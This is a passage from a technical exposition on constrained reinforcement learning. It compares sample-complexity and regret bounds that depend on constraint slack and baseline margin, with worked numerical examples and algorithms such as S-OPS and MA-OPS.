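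Substituting ε′ = εζ/H turns this into H⁵·log(1/δ)/(ε²ζ²) samples for each action, and multiplying by the SA actions gives the theorem.

In the numerical example, a sample contributes at most about 2.6 millionths of a unit. With δ = 0.05 the required total is about 2.65 units, so the learner needs at least a million samples of each action. A million samples produce about 10,100 exits from the loop for an ordinary action and about 9,940 for the special action. The difference of 160 is only 1.6 times the typical random variation of 100, so even a million samples barely distinguish the two actions. With 1,023 gadgets and 10 actions each, the learner needs at least ten billion samples in total.

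This proof avoids the gaps that Zurek and Chen found in the proof of the 2013 lower bound for unconstrained problems. In the 2013 construction, one unknown parameter affected several state-action pairs, so samples of one pair gave information about others, which the proof did not account for. The 2013 proof also treated errors at different pairs as independent, but they can be dependent when the learner chooses each sample based on earlier ones. The proof here avoids both problems by comparing two problem instances that differ in a single pair, and it covers learners that choose samples this way.

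### The size of the penalty

The bound is the unconstrained benchmark multiplied by a simple factor:

SA·H⁵/(ε²ζ²) = (SA·H³/ε²) · (H/ζ)².

For γ = 0.99, a slack of 10 gives a factor of 100 and a slack of 1 gives 10,000. When ζ = H, the factor is 1, so there is no penalty. This is expected because the slack can equal H only if b = 0, and then every policy satisfies the constraint.

The factor is the inverse square of the normalised slack ζ/H. A policy class with a normalised slack of 0.1 therefore carries a worst-case penalty of 100 whether the horizon is 10 or 10,000. The fifth power of H in the theorem makes long horizons look worse than they are, because a fixed raw slack becomes a smaller fraction of the scale as H grows. If the reward error is also measured as a fraction of H, the bound becomes

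SA·H / ((ε/H)² · (ζ/H)²).

Doubling H multiplies the bound by 32 if ε and ζ stay fixed, but only by 2 if ε/H and ζ/H do.

The warehouse robots from earlier had normalised slacks of 0.18 and 0.005, which correspond to factors of 31 and 40,000. The theorem shows that these factors have the right order for the hardest problems with those slacks.

These factors leave out constants, which can be large. In an unconstrained version of the numerical example, where the three loops are worth 50, 52.3 and 55, the same calculation gives about 6,400 samples per action. The constraint raises this to a million, about 160 times as many, whereas (H/ζ)² is 10,000. The increase is smaller because a loop in the example is worth only H/2 and the magnification is ve/(4ζ), so an error e in the constraint value reduces the reward by He/(8ζ) rather than He/ζ. Squaring the 1/8 gives the missing factor of 1/64. The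 requirement still scales as 1/ζ², so reducing ζ from 1 to 0.1 and adjusting the loops accordingly raises it from a million samples per action to about a hundred million.

### Possible ways around the bound

A better algorithm cannot avoid the bound, because the proof assumes nothing about how the algorithm works. The algorithm may build a model or estimate values directly, use unlimited computing time, and choose each sample based on everything it has seen. Adaptive sampling often saves data by letting a learner stop sampling actions that look poor, but it does not help on M₀, which has no special action to find and concentrate on. The learner must rule out each of the SA candidates separately.

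The theorem assumes that the learner knows r and c, which are identical in all the problems. A loop's constraint value also depends on how long the agent stays in it, so the learner can't determine that value just from knowing that each step has a constraint reward of 0.8. Having to estimate r and c as well could only make the learner's task harder.

The lower bound holds even if the learner knows the slack or a safe policy. Every problem in the family has slack exactly ζ, so knowing ζ doesn't help the learner distinguish them. Knowing the safest policy and its exact constraint value doesn't help either, because the safe action works the same way in every problem. The learner still has to find out how much reward it can add to this policy without breaking the constraint. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses the same design for long-run average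 reward. All the problems in its hard family have slack exactly ζ, and its lower bound also grows as 1/(ε²ζ²), but the bound covers only a restricted class of algorithms.

A learner might start with an approximate model of the environment, such as an engineering simulation, and use samples only to correct it. Feng and colleagues found that in unconstrained problems, such a model helps by letting the learner rule out clearly inferior actions, so it needs samples only for the rest. If all actions in every state are equally good under the approximate model, the learner can't rule any out, and in the worst case the model doesn't reduce the order of the number of samples needed.

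In the constrained family too, the learner may know M₀ completely, and may even know that the true problem is either M₀ or one of the alternatives. The proof still applies because all the candidate actions look the same in M₀. In the numerical example, M₀ is accurate to within 0.00017 in every transition probability, but the learner still needs a million samples of each action.

The lower bound holds whatever kind of policy an algorithm returns, including the mixture of stored policies returned by the primal-dual algorithm. The proof writes the problem as a linear programme in the discounted visits to each state-action pair, and its solution limits what any policy can earn. A mixture is subject to the same limit because its visits are the average of those of its component policies. The limit also applies to a policy that remembers the past, because some policy without memory produces the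 same visits.

Allowing a higher failure probability δ lowers the bound relatively little, because the bound depends on δ only through a logarithm. Raising δ from 0.0001 to 0.05 cuts the bound by a factor of about three, while the slack in the example raises it by a factor of about 160.

Relaxing the constraint itself, even slightly, has a much larger effect. If the learner in the example may violate the constraint by 1, the effective threshold falls from 41 to 40. Every loop meets this threshold on its own, so the agent can take the risky action every time and earn at least 50. The learner therefore needs no samples.

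## What changes when small violations are allowed

A learner that may violate the constraint by up to ε needs no extra samples when the slack is small. Vaswani and colleagues prove that such a learner can solve every constrained problem with about SA·H³/ε² simulator samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the unconstrained benchmark. That is 100 million samples for each of the two warehouse robots, compared with bounds of 3.1 billion and 4 trillion under the strict standard.

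In the crowded warehouse, the allowed violation is twice as large as the slack. The robot has to reach a constraint value of 2, but with ε = 0.1, a value of 1.9 is enough.

### Loosening the limit

The main change from the algorithm for strict feasibility is that the learner loosens the limit to b − 3ε/8, rather than tightening it to b + Δ, before solving the estimated problem. The learner collects enough samples to estimate the constraint values of the optimal policy π* and the returned mixture to within 3ε/8.

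The true constraint value of π* is at least b, so its estimated value is at least b − 3ε/8, which satisfies the loosened limit. The best policy under that limit therefore earns at least as much reward as π* in the estimated model. Loosening the limit removes the possible loss of 2Δλ* under the strict standard, which was the only loss magnified by H/ζ. The remaining reward loss has four sources of at most ε/4 each: the random bonuses, the solver's error, and the errors in the two policies' estimated rewards.

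The violation also totals at most ε, with 3ε/8 from the looser limit, up to ε/4 from the solver, and up to 3ε/8 from estimation error. Since each error only has to be of order ε, about H³/ε² samples per state-action pair are enough.

The solver still needs a cap on the multiplier. Under the strict standard the cap was of order H/ζ, but loosening the limit creates additional slack. The safest policy has a true constraint value of at least b. If the learner estimates that value to within 3ε/16, the policy exceeds the loosened limit by at least 3ε/16 in the estimated model, however small ζ is. The multiplier is then at most about 16H/(3ε), so the learner can set the cap without knowing ζ. The printed proof requires an accuracy of only 5ε/4 for this policy, which would not guarantee any slack. Using 3ε/16 fixes this and changes the number of samples only by a constant factor.

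A cap of order H/ε leads to about H⁴/ε⁴ primal-dual iterations. Ignoring constants, this is 100 million iterations in the crowded warehouse, compared with 16 trillion under the strict standard. As before, these iterations need no new data.

The earlier two-action example shows how much room the relaxed standard gives. With H = 1, ζ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, a learner must play the safe action between 50% and 55% of the time to meet the strict standard, but between 25% and 55% to meet the relaxed one. If the slack ζ falls to 0.01, the strict range stays the same but becomes harder to locate, because the constraint value barely changes with the choice of action. The relaxed range widens to 0–55%, because always playing the risky action violates the constraint by only 0.01, which is less than ε.

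### An earlier bound that depended on slack

Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, had already proved a bound for the relaxed standard, but theirs grows as 1/ζ². With errors and slack expressed as fractions of H, the two bounds are:

- Bai and colleagues: SA·H² / ((ε/H)² · (ζ/H)²)
- Vaswani and colleagues: SA·H / (ε/H)²

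With H = 10 and a normalised slack of 0.1, the older bound is 1,000 times as large. Bai and colleagues obtained a bound of the same order for zero violation by tightening the limit, so allowing violations did not reduce the order of their bound. The newer theorem shows that the learning problem itself does not require the 1/ζ² in their relaxed bound.

The factor arose because their algorithm draws a new sample in every iteration to make a small, noisy adjustment to the policy and the multiplier. The policy adjustment depends on the combined reward, in which the multiplier weights the constraint reward. The multiplier can be as large as a constant divided by the slack, so the noise can grow in the same proportion, and the number of samples needed to average it out is proportional to the square of the noise. In Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm, a large multiplier changes how the solver weights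 quantities the learner has already estimated, without adding sampling noise.

Loosening the limit by ε/2 makes the slack at least ε/2, so ζ can be removed from the older bound, but the bound then grows as 1/ε⁴. Reducing this to 1/ε² also depends on reusing the samples.

### Between the two standards

A designer might accept a reward loss of 0.05 but a violation of only 0.001. Vaswani and colleagues analyse only the cases where the permitted violation is ε or zero. The argument below extends their reasoning to a separate violation tolerance τ, no larger than ε. This extension is not a published theorem, and it ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

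Suppose the learner can estimate constraint values to within e and moves the enforced limit from b to b + x. A positive x tightens the limit and a negative x loosens it.

- The returned policy has a true constraint value of at least b + x − e. To keep the violation within τ, the learner needs e − x ≤ τ.
- The optimal policy may appear to fall short of the enforced limit by e + x. Making up the shortfall costs up to about H(e + x)/ζ in reward, so the learner needs e + x ≤ εζ/H.

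Adding the two conditions gives

e ≤ (τ + εζ/H)/2.

The required accuracy is thus the average of τ and εζ/H, which is within a factor of two of whichever is larger. The total number of samples is about

SA·H³ / max(τ, εζ/H)².

When the tolerance τ is above εζ/H, the learner loosens the limit, and the sample requirement depends on τ but not on the slack. Below that threshold, the learner tightens the limit, and the sample requirement is as high as for zero violation.

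The table illustrates this for H = 1 and ε = 0.05, using the number of samples needed to estimate a single average to the required accuracy.

| Violation tolerance τ | Samples with ζ = 0.1 | Samples with ζ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 0.005 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.0005 | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |
| 0 | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |

As τ shrinks, the sample requirement stops rising at τ = 0.005 with slack 0.1 and at τ = 0.0005 with slack 0.01. These figures assume the largest possible multiplier, H/ζ. In the two-action example with slack 0.1, the multiplier is half that size and the learner plays the uncertain action only about half the time, so the requirement levels off at about 10,000 samples.

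So far this shows only that the stated number of samples is enough. A simple conversion shows that it is also necessary in the worst case. Take any learner that violates its limit by at most τ, and give it the limit b + τ. The policy it returns then satisfies the real limit b, so it meets the strict standard, though at some cost in reward. To bound that cost, consider an agent that follows the safest policy with probability τ/ζ and the optimal policy otherwise. It gains a margin of at least τ and loses at most Hτ/ζ in reward. The converted learner is therefore within ε + Hτ/ζ of the best reward, and the lower bound for strict feasibility applies to it. Putting this error in place of ε gives

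SA·H⁵ / ((ε + Hτ/ζ)²ζ²) = SA·H³ / (τ + εζ/H)²,

which has the same order as the upper bound. The argument works when τ is at most a small fraction of ζ, because the strict lower bound covers only reward errors below a fixed fraction of H.

In the crowded warehouse, the crossover tolerance is 0.0005. If the robot may fall short of its required value of 2 by 0.01, the formula gives 10 billion samples instead of 4 trillion. But if the robot must reach 2, the designer has to set the learner's requirement at 2.01 to get this saving. The stricter requirement can reduce the best attainable reward by up to Hτ/ζ = 2, on a scale from 0 to 10.

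### Counting violations during learning

Many agents have no simulator and must learn while acting. For these agents, researchers measure regret, the total reward lost over T episodes compared with always using the best feasible policy, and the total constraint violation over the same episodes. Even without constraints, regret of order √T is unavoidable in the worst case. An algorithm whose regret and violation both grow as √T meets the online counterpart of the relaxed standard, because its average regret and violation per episode shrink as 1/√T and fall to ε after about 1/ε² episodes.

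A signed total of the violations adds the amounts by which some episodes' policies miss the limit and subtracts the amounts by which others satisfy it with room to spare. A positive total counts only the misses. If an agent breaks the constraint by 0.1 in half of 10,000 episodes and satisfies it with 0.1 to spare in the other half, the signed total is zero but the positive total is 500. Primal-dual methods can behave like this because their policies may keep switching between extremes.

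A signed total makes sense for a power budget, where a saving today can offset an excess tomorrow. It makes little sense for accidents because, as Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, avoiding one collision does not repair an earlier crash. Their positive total does not allow this kind of offsetting, but it still counts only violations in expectation.

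### Optimism about the constraint

Several methods achieve √T regret and √T violation without assuming any slack, by allowing policies that might satisfy the constraint given the data so far. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) analyses one based on linear programming. Before each episode, the learner finds the transition probabilities and costs that are consistent with its data. It then chooses the policy and the plausible model that together give the best result while satisfying the constraint in that model.

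With high probability, the true model is among the plausible ones, so the truly optimal policy is always available to the learner. The policy it chooses looks at least as good, which limits the regret. That policy may violate the real constraint, but only by as much as the plausible models differ from the truth in the states it visits. Visiting those states yields new data about them, so the possible violation shrinks, and the sum of the positive violations grows only as √T.

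Optimism keeps the optimal policy feasible despite estimation error, as the looser limit does in the simulator setting. The learner therefore never has to give up H/ζ units of reward per unit of apparent shortfall to correct it. The allowance also shrinks as data accumulate. The drawback is that the learner has to solve a large linear programme, with on the order of S²A variables for each step of an episode. Efroni and colleagues also give a version that uses a single optimistic model and needs less computation, but the terms in its bounds that do not grow with T are larger.

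Stradi and colleagues show that the same idea works when an adversary chooses new losses in every episode and the constraint costs come from a fixed distribution. Their algorithm, SV-OPS, updates its policy as if there were no constraint, then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the constraint under the lowest plausible costs. The set of such policies shrinks towards the feasible set and, with high probability, always contains it. Regret and positive violation are both of order √T, and the only assumption about the constraint is that some policy satisfies it.

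Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Primal-Dual Methods in Bandits with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, use optimistic sets for bandits, which are problems without states where the learner repeatedly chooses among a few actions. When costs come from a fixed distribution, they also obtain regret and total violation of order √T without slack. Their total lets margins in some rounds offset violations in others, but they show that the expected violation in the current round converges to zero, so the learner cannot keep alternating between large violations and large margins. They report that earlier primal-dual methods needed slack to avoid regret of order T^(3/4).

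### Why primal-dual proofs rely on slack

The T^(3/4) comes from a gap in the usual primal-dual argument. Scale the reward in each episode to lie between 0 and 1, measure slack on the same scale, and cap the multiplier at M. The policy is then learning from a combined reward whose size grows with M, and its regret on that combined reward is of order (1 + M)√T. Together with a similar bound for the multiplier's updates, this gives, up to constants,

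regret + M · violation ≤ (1 + M)√T,

where the violation is the signed total. The same right-hand side also bounds the regret alone.

The inequality does not directly bound the violation, because the regret can be negative. A learner that breaks the constraint may earn more reward than the best feasible policy, and the inequality then allows a large violation. Finishing the proof requires a bound on how much reward a learner can gain by violating the constraint.

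With slack ζ, each unit of violation can increase reward by at most λ* ≤ 1/ζ, so the regret is at least −violation/ζ. Setting M = 2/ζ then keeps the violation to order √T, but the bound on the regret becomes (1 + 2/ζ)√T. The factor of 1/ζ arises because the cap M has to exceed the largest possible gain in reward per unit of violation. Efroni and colleagues also analyse a dual method of this type. Its regret bound includes a term proportional to an upper bound on the multiplier, and its violation bound covers only the signed total of the violations.

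Without slack, we can still use the trivial bound that regret is at least −T. The violation is then at most about T/M + √T, and the regret is at most about M√T. The best compromise is M = T^(1/4), which makes both bounds of order T^(3/4). For 10,000 episodes, T^(3/4) is 1,000, while √T is 100.

*A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2026) proves results that fit this explanation. The learner in this problem receives some information about the situation before each choice. When the comparison policy satisfies the constraint only in expectation, the paper's primal-dual method has T^(3/4) bounds for regret and violation. Both bounds improve to √T if the learner's average regret is not negative. These are upper bounds for one method, so they don't show that its regret or violation ever grows as fast as T^(3/4).

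Capping the multiplier at 2/ζ also requires knowing ζ or a lower bound on it. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2024), in *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization*, avoid this requirement with learning rules that have low regret over every stretch of the run. They prove that the multipliers then stay bounded without an explicit cap. Their method works when the slack is unknown, but it still assumes that the slack is positive.

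### Replacing the drift that slack supplies

Other primal-dual proofs treat the multiplier as a running balance, which rises when the learner violates the constraint and falls when it has room to spare. When the balance is high, the learner gives the constraint a large weight and moves towards its safest choice, which lowers the balance by about ζ per round on average. This downward drift keeps the balance from growing too large. Clearing a balance of 100 takes about 1,000 rounds with ζ = 0.1, but about 100,000 rounds with ζ = 0.001.

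*Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) traces the dependence on slack in a 2017 analysis to this drift. The paper studies a problem without states, in which the learner chooses a point from a convex set in each round and then sees that round's loss and constraint functions. In the 2017 proof, the drift proportional to ζ is the only term that reduces the balance, and the resulting violation bound is of order √T/ζ.

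Their own method lowers the balance deliberately. If Q_t is the balance before round t and g_t the violation in that round, the update is

Q_(t+1) = Q_t + g_t − R_t,

where R_t is an adjustment called a regulariser. The learner chooses R_t according to how heavily it has been weighting the constraint, so that the adjustments offset the term in the regret analysis that would otherwise let the balance grow. This works even if no choice satisfies the constraint with room to spare.

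The adjustment has a cost of its own. Since the balance starts at zero, adding up the updates shows that

total violation = final balance + total of all R_t.

Subtracting too much would keep the balance low while the real violations accumulated. Yu and colleagues prove that their choice of R_t avoids this, with expected regret of order √T and expected violation of order √T·log T, neither of which depends on slack. When the constraints come from a fixed distribution, the violation total is signed, so rounds with room to spare offset rounds that violate the constraint. Yu and colleagues get the same rate for the positive total, which counts only the violations, when the comparison point must satisfy the constraint in every round.

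Their setting has no unknown transitions, so the result doesn't directly apply to constrained Markov decision processes. But it shows that a primal-dual method can work without slack, and that the 1/ζ in the 2017 bound came from how the multiplier was controlled. Working without slack requires allowing violations of order √T. Stradi and colleagues prove that a learner whose violations must grow more slowly than √T can't avoid a factor of 1/ζ in its regret.

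## Regret when every episode must satisfy the constraint

An agent that learns on real machines or real customers may have to satisfy the constraint in every episode, including the first. In October 2026, Zuo and Stradi determined how much reward this costs. The lowest regret that such a learner can guarantee over T episodes is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

√T/ζ + 1/(dζ),

where ζ is the slack and d is the margin of a safe policy that the learner knows at the start. The √T/ζ term grows for as long as the learner keeps learning. The 1/(dζ) term is a one-off cost of exploring safely when the known policy leaves little room for experiments.

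### Why the learner needs a safe start

Papers in this area limit a policy's expected cost, and the policy's margin is the limit minus that cost. The learner has to choose its first policy before it has any data, so that policy may break the limit unless the learner already knows one that meets it. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, therefore call a known safe action "absolutely necessary". Stradi and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can both be safe in every round and have regret that grows more slowly than T, even in simple bandit problems.

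The known safe policy is the baseline, and d is the baseline margin. Suppose a company wants its app notifications to keep users engaged, but no more than 5% of users may opt out. If its current strategy has an opt-out rate of 4%, then d = 0.01. If the lowest possible rate is 1%, under a strategy the company hasn't found yet, then ζ = 0.04. Zuo and Stradi calculate d from a known upper bound on the baseline's cost, so if the company can only be sure its current rate is below 4.9%, then d = 0.001, whatever the true rate is.

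The baseline needs a positive margin because the learner uses that margin to pay for experiments. Suppose the learner wants to try a new policy whose expected cost might exceed the limit by e. If it runs the new policy with probability p and the baseline otherwise, the expected cost stays within the limit when

p·e ≤ (1 − p)·d, or p ≤ d/(d + e).

With e = 0.3, a baseline margin of 0.1 lets the learner run the new policy in a quarter of episodes. This falls to about 3% with a margin of 0.01, and to zero with no margin.

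Like the mixtures of policies described earlier, this one is safe only in expectation. Pacchiano and colleagues also consider a stricter rule, under which every chosen action must itself meet the limit. In an ordinary bandit, knowing one safe action is not enough to learn under this rule, because playing it reveals nothing about the others. Their algorithm for this rule requires actions that vary continuously and have related costs, so that the learner can move gradually from the safe action towards riskier ones.

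The baseline's reward matters as well as its margin. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the baseline has reward r₀ and margin d, Pacchiano and colleagues prove regret bounds with a factor of (1 − r₀)/d. A baseline with reward 0.9 and margin 0.01 gives a factor of 10, the same as a baseline with reward 0 and margin 0.1. If the learner knows that the baseline is safe but not its reward or margin, it can play only the baseline until it has estimated both. This adds regret of order (1 − r₀)/d² or 1/(1 − r₀), whichever is larger, ignoring logarithmic factors.

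### Why regret of order √T/ζ is unavoidable

Stradi and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose total violation grows more slowly than √T must, on some problem, have regret of order at least √T/ζ. Zuo and Stradi extend the construction so that the baseline margin can differ from the slack. Their version has one state, one decision per episode and a cost limit of 1/2. It consists of two problems, A and B, that differ only in the expected cost of one action:

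| Action | Loss | Expected cost in A | Expected cost in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1/2 | 1/2 − d | 1/2 − d |
| Zero-loss action | 0 | 1/2 + 1/(8√T) | 1/2 |
| Safest action | 1/2 | 1/2 − ζ | 1/2 − ζ |

A loss is a reward with its sign reversed, so the learner wants it to be small. In problem B, the zero-loss action sits exactly at the limit, and the best policy always plays it. In problem A, the same action exceeds the limit by x = 1/(8√T). To stay safe there, the learner must give the other two actions a share of at least

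x/(x + ζ)

in every episode. It can reach this minimum only by using the safest action, since the baseline offsets less cost each time.

For T = 10,000, the excess x is 0.00125. Each play of the zero-loss action gives an observed cost of 0 or 1. Over 10,000 plays, the expected number of ones is 5,012.5 in problem A and 5,000 in problem B, but the count typically varies by about 50 by chance, so the learner can't reliably tell the problems apart even by the end of the run. Because it has to be safe in problem A, it must also play the worse actions in problem B, where they only lose reward. Zuo and Stradi prove that this happens with probability at least 3/4 − δ, where δ is the learner's permitted probability of breaking the constraint.

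The regret in problem B is half a unit for each play of a worse action:

| Slack ζ | Required share of worse actions | Plays in 10,000 episodes | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 123 | 62 |
| 0.01 | 11.1% | 1,111 | 556 |

When x is small compared with ζ, the regret is approximately Tx/(2ζ), which equals √T/(16ζ). The largest excess that can go undetected for T episodes shrinks as 1/√T, but the learner has to guard against it in all T episodes, so the regret grows as √T. The factor of 1/ζ appears because the safest action offsets only ζ units of cost each time, which also causes the magnification in the simulator setting.

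The construction has no transitions to learn and, as in the simulator lower bound, knowing the rewards and the safest option in advance wouldn't help the learner. The bound therefore applies even when d = ζ. However, it is a worst-case bound for each T, and the hard problem changes with T. If the excess stayed at 0.00125 while T grew, the learner would eventually detect it.

The same calculation shows how much violation would remove the extra regret. In problem A, a learner whose violations total at most V must play the worse actions at least (Tx − V)/(x + ζ) times, where Tx = √T/8, or 12.5 for 10,000 episodes. A learner allowed 12.5 units of violation can always play the zero-loss action, and one allowed half as much must play the worse actions half as many times as a learner allowed none. If V grows more slowly than √T, it eventually becomes negligible next to √T/8, and the full bound applies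 again. SV-OPS, the optimistic method, can avoid the factor of 1/ζ because its violations grow as √T.

Stradi and colleagues' printed proof requires a minimum share of safe play in every episode, but a limit on total violation doesn't guarantee one. Summing over episodes, as in the calculation above, fixes this step and gives the same rate.

### What a weak baseline adds

A small baseline margin creates a separate cost, because it limits how quickly the learner can collect information. Zuo and Stradi show this with another pair of problems, C and D, again with a cost limit of 1/2:

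| Action | Loss | Expected cost in C | Expected cost in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1/2 − d | 1/2 − d |
| Action 1 | 0 | 1/2 − ζ | 1/2 + 2ζ |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1/2 + 2ζ | 1/2 − ζ |

In each problem, one of the zero-loss actions is also the safest. A learner that knew which action this was could always play it and have no regret. Until the learner finds out, each of its policies must meet the limit in both problems.

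The best it can do is to divide its experiments equally between actions 1 and 2. Their average cost is ζ/2 above the limit, and the baseline has to offset this excess. If p is the total probability of playing either action, safety requires

p·ζ/2 ≤ (1 − p)·d, or p ≤ 2d/(ζ + 2d).

With ζ = 0.1 and d = 0.001, the learner can experiment in only about 2% of episodes. It has to tell an expected cost of 0.4 from one of 0.7, and each observation supplies about 0.19 units of information, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence as before. Distinguishing the problems with a 5% error probability takes about 2.65 units, or 14 observations. Collecting them takes about 700 episodes, and the learner loses a full unit of reward in nearly all of those episodes. If the baseline margin were 0.01, the learner could experiment in one episode out of six and would need only about 84 episodes.

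In general, the probability of an experiment is at most about 2d/ζ. The information from each experiment is proportional to ζ², because the two possible costs differ by 3ζ. Multiplying these gives information of order dζ per episode, so a safe learner needs on the order of 1/(dζ) episodes to identify the better action, and it loses substantial reward in each one.

Zuo and Stradi combine the two constructions into one theorem for margins d ≤ ζ ≤ 1/8 and runs of T ≥ 1/(dζ) episodes. If an algorithm satisfies the constraint in all episodes with probability at least 1 − δ on every problem with these margins, then on some problem its regret is at least of order √T/ζ + 1/(dζ) with probability at least 3/4 − 2δ. The theorem's constant is only 1/1,728, so the bound is more informative about rates than about the regret to expect in a particular application.

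The two terms are equal at T = 1/d². With d = 0.001, the term due to the weak baseline is larger until about a million episodes. After that, the √T/ζ term is larger, and the quality of the baseline matters less and less.

### Which powers of the margins were avoidable

Several algorithms had regret bounds that depended more heavily on the margins than the lower bound requires. One of these is S-OPS, or Safe Optimistic Policy Search, which Stradi and colleagues designed for learners with a known baseline. In each episode, it chooses a promising policy in the same way as SV-OPS and computes a pessimistic upper bound on that policy's cost. If the upper bound exceeds the limit by e, it runs the baseline with probability

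q = e/(e + d)

and the promising policy otherwise. This is the mixing rule from the start of the section, with the learner's uncertainty included in e.

S-OPS is the earlier example of a loose proof. Its original regret bound was of order √T/d² for d below 1. To limit how often the algorithm runs the baseline, the proof bounds the sum of the probabilities q. Since q is at most e/d, this gives one factor of 1/d. The uncertainty in e shrinks only when the learner runs the promising policy, and the original proof used a lower bound of order d on the probability of that happening. Dividing by this lower bound gave the second factor of 1/d.

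Zuo and Stradi keep the exact relation

q = (1 − q)·e/d.

The learner runs the promising policy and collects data about it with probability 1 − q, so the product (1 − q)·e weights the uncertainty e by how often the learner has a chance to reduce it. Zuo and Stradi show that these products add up to order √T, which leaves a single factor of 1/d.

The improved bound of √T/d is still much larger than √T/ζ when the baseline is weak. S-OPS keeps returning to its original baseline for the whole run, even if it discovers much safer policies along the way. Zuo and Stradi's new algorithm, MA-OPS, or Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search, begins by looking for a better baseline:

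1. It finds the policy with the largest margin under the most favourable costs and transitions that fit the data. With high probability, this optimistic margin is at least ζ.
2. It calculates the same policy's margin under the least favourable costs and transitions.
3. If the original baseline margin is at least half the optimistic margin, the search ends and the algorithm keeps that baseline. If the new policy's pessimistic margin is at least half the optimistic margin, the search ends and the new policy becomes the baseline.
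4. Otherwise, it mixes the new policy with the original baseline until it has run the new policy once, and then returns to step 1 with the extra data.

The resulting baseline has a margin of at least ζ/2. MA-OPS then runs S-OPS with this baseline for the remaining episodes, which gives regret of order √T/ζ. MA-OPS doesn't require the value of ζ in advance.

The length of the search explains the other term. Estimating a margin to within a fraction of ζ takes about 1/ζ² exploratory episodes. Over n such episodes, the gaps between the optimistic and pessimistic margins add up to about √n, which is 1/ζ when n = 1/ζ². These gaps bound the possible excess costs. Before running a policy that might exceed the limit by e, the algorithm runs at most e/d baseline episodes on average. The search therefore takes on the order of 1/(dζ) episodes in total. With ζ = 0.1 and d = 0.001, and ignoring constants,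 a search of 10,000 episodes includes 100 exploratory ones.

Constant Violation Optimistic Policy Search (CV-OPS) is Stradi and colleagues' algorithm for learners that don't know a safe policy. It finds one by trial and error, breaking the constraint if necessary, and then runs S-OPS with it. The search lasts at most on the order of 1/ζ⁴ episodes, which also limits the total violation. The fourth power is also an artifact of the proof. They derive an inequality of the form tζ ≤ C·√(t log t) for the search length t, then replace √(t log t) with the larger t^(3/4). Solving the inequality directly would give order 1/ζ², up to a logarithmic factor.

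The table compares the published bounds, ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the size of the problem. The example uses a million episodes, ζ = 0.1 and d = 0.01.

| Algorithm | Regret bound | Example | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-OPS, original analysis | √T/d² | 10,000,000 | 0 |
| S-OPS, new analysis | √T/d | 100,000 | 0 |
| CV-OPS | √T/ζ² + 1/ζ⁴ | 110,000 | 1/ζ⁴ |
| MA-OPS | √T/ζ + 1/(dζ) | 11,000 | 0 |

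If the learner can lose at most one unit per episode, its regret can't exceed a million, so the original S-OPS bound gives no information in this example.

All of these upper bounds allow an adversary to change the losses between episodes. The lower bound uses fixed losses, so its dependence on the margins doesn't come from an adversary. MA-OPS matches the lower bound only in its dependence on T, d and ζ. The hard problems have one state, three actions and one step per episode, so the lower bound doesn't show how regret must grow with the size of the problem.

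### Bandits and limits on every step

Earlier lower bounds established that a small margin has some cost, but not that it must multiply √T. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, studied a bandit with K actions, fixed reward distributions and a known safe action. Their algorithm has regret of order √(KT)/d, while their lower bound is of order

max(√(KT), 1/d²).

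With four actions and d = 0.1, the 1/d² term is larger only for the first 2,500 rounds. After that, the lower bound is the same as for a bandit without constraints. Problems A and B close this gap in the dependence on T and the margin when d = ζ, because they are bandits with three actions and fixed losses.

The 1/d² term in the later paper by Pacchiano and colleagues is compatible with the smaller 1/(dζ) term in the MA-OPS bound. Zuo and Stradi explain that the 1/d² term comes from a problem in which the baseline is already the safest policy, so d = ζ and the two terms are equal. When a safer policy exists, a learner can find it and avoid part of the regret. With d = 0.01 and ζ = 0.1, for example, the 1/d² term is 10,000 and the 1/(dζ) term is 1,000.

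Zuo and Stradi also describe a 2025 result by Genalti and colleagues for bandits with adversarial losses, which includes a worst-case lower bound of order √T/ζ and an algorithm with the same dependence on T and ζ. Their main analysis assumes that the learner knows the safest strategy and its costs from the start, so it doesn't measure the effect of starting from a weaker baseline.

A stricter safety requirement applies the limit to every step instead of to the expected total over an episode. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) studies problems where an action can be harmless now but lead to a state where every available action might break the limit. Its algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode and allows an action only if all the states it might lead to are safe. The algorithm must start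 with a known set of safe states and actions, because it could otherwise break the limit in the first episode.

For T episodes of L steps, with n features describing the transitions, Shi and colleagues prove a lower bound of order

max(nL√T, L/Δ²).

Here Δ is the margin of the known safe start, minus an allowance for how much the cost can vary with the next state. The algorithm's regret is of order n^(3/2)·L³·√T/Δ. As in the 2020 bandit result, the lower bound shows that a small Δ must increase regret, but Δ no longer affects the bound once T is large. Problems A and B don't settle the question here, because their policies use safe actions to offset the cost of unsafe ones, which a limit on every step forbids.

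### From regret to sample complexity

Regret of order √T/ζ and a sample complexity of order 1/(ε²ζ²) may look like different dependences on slack, but they are equivalent. Suppose the rewards are fixed and the learner satisfies the constraint in all T episodes. At the end, it can return a random mixture of its T policies, which also satisfies the constraint. The mixture's expected reward falls short of the best by the total regret divided by T. For this shortfall to be at most ε, each part of the regret has to be small enough:

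- √T/ζ divided by T is at most ε when T ≥ 1/(ε²ζ²).
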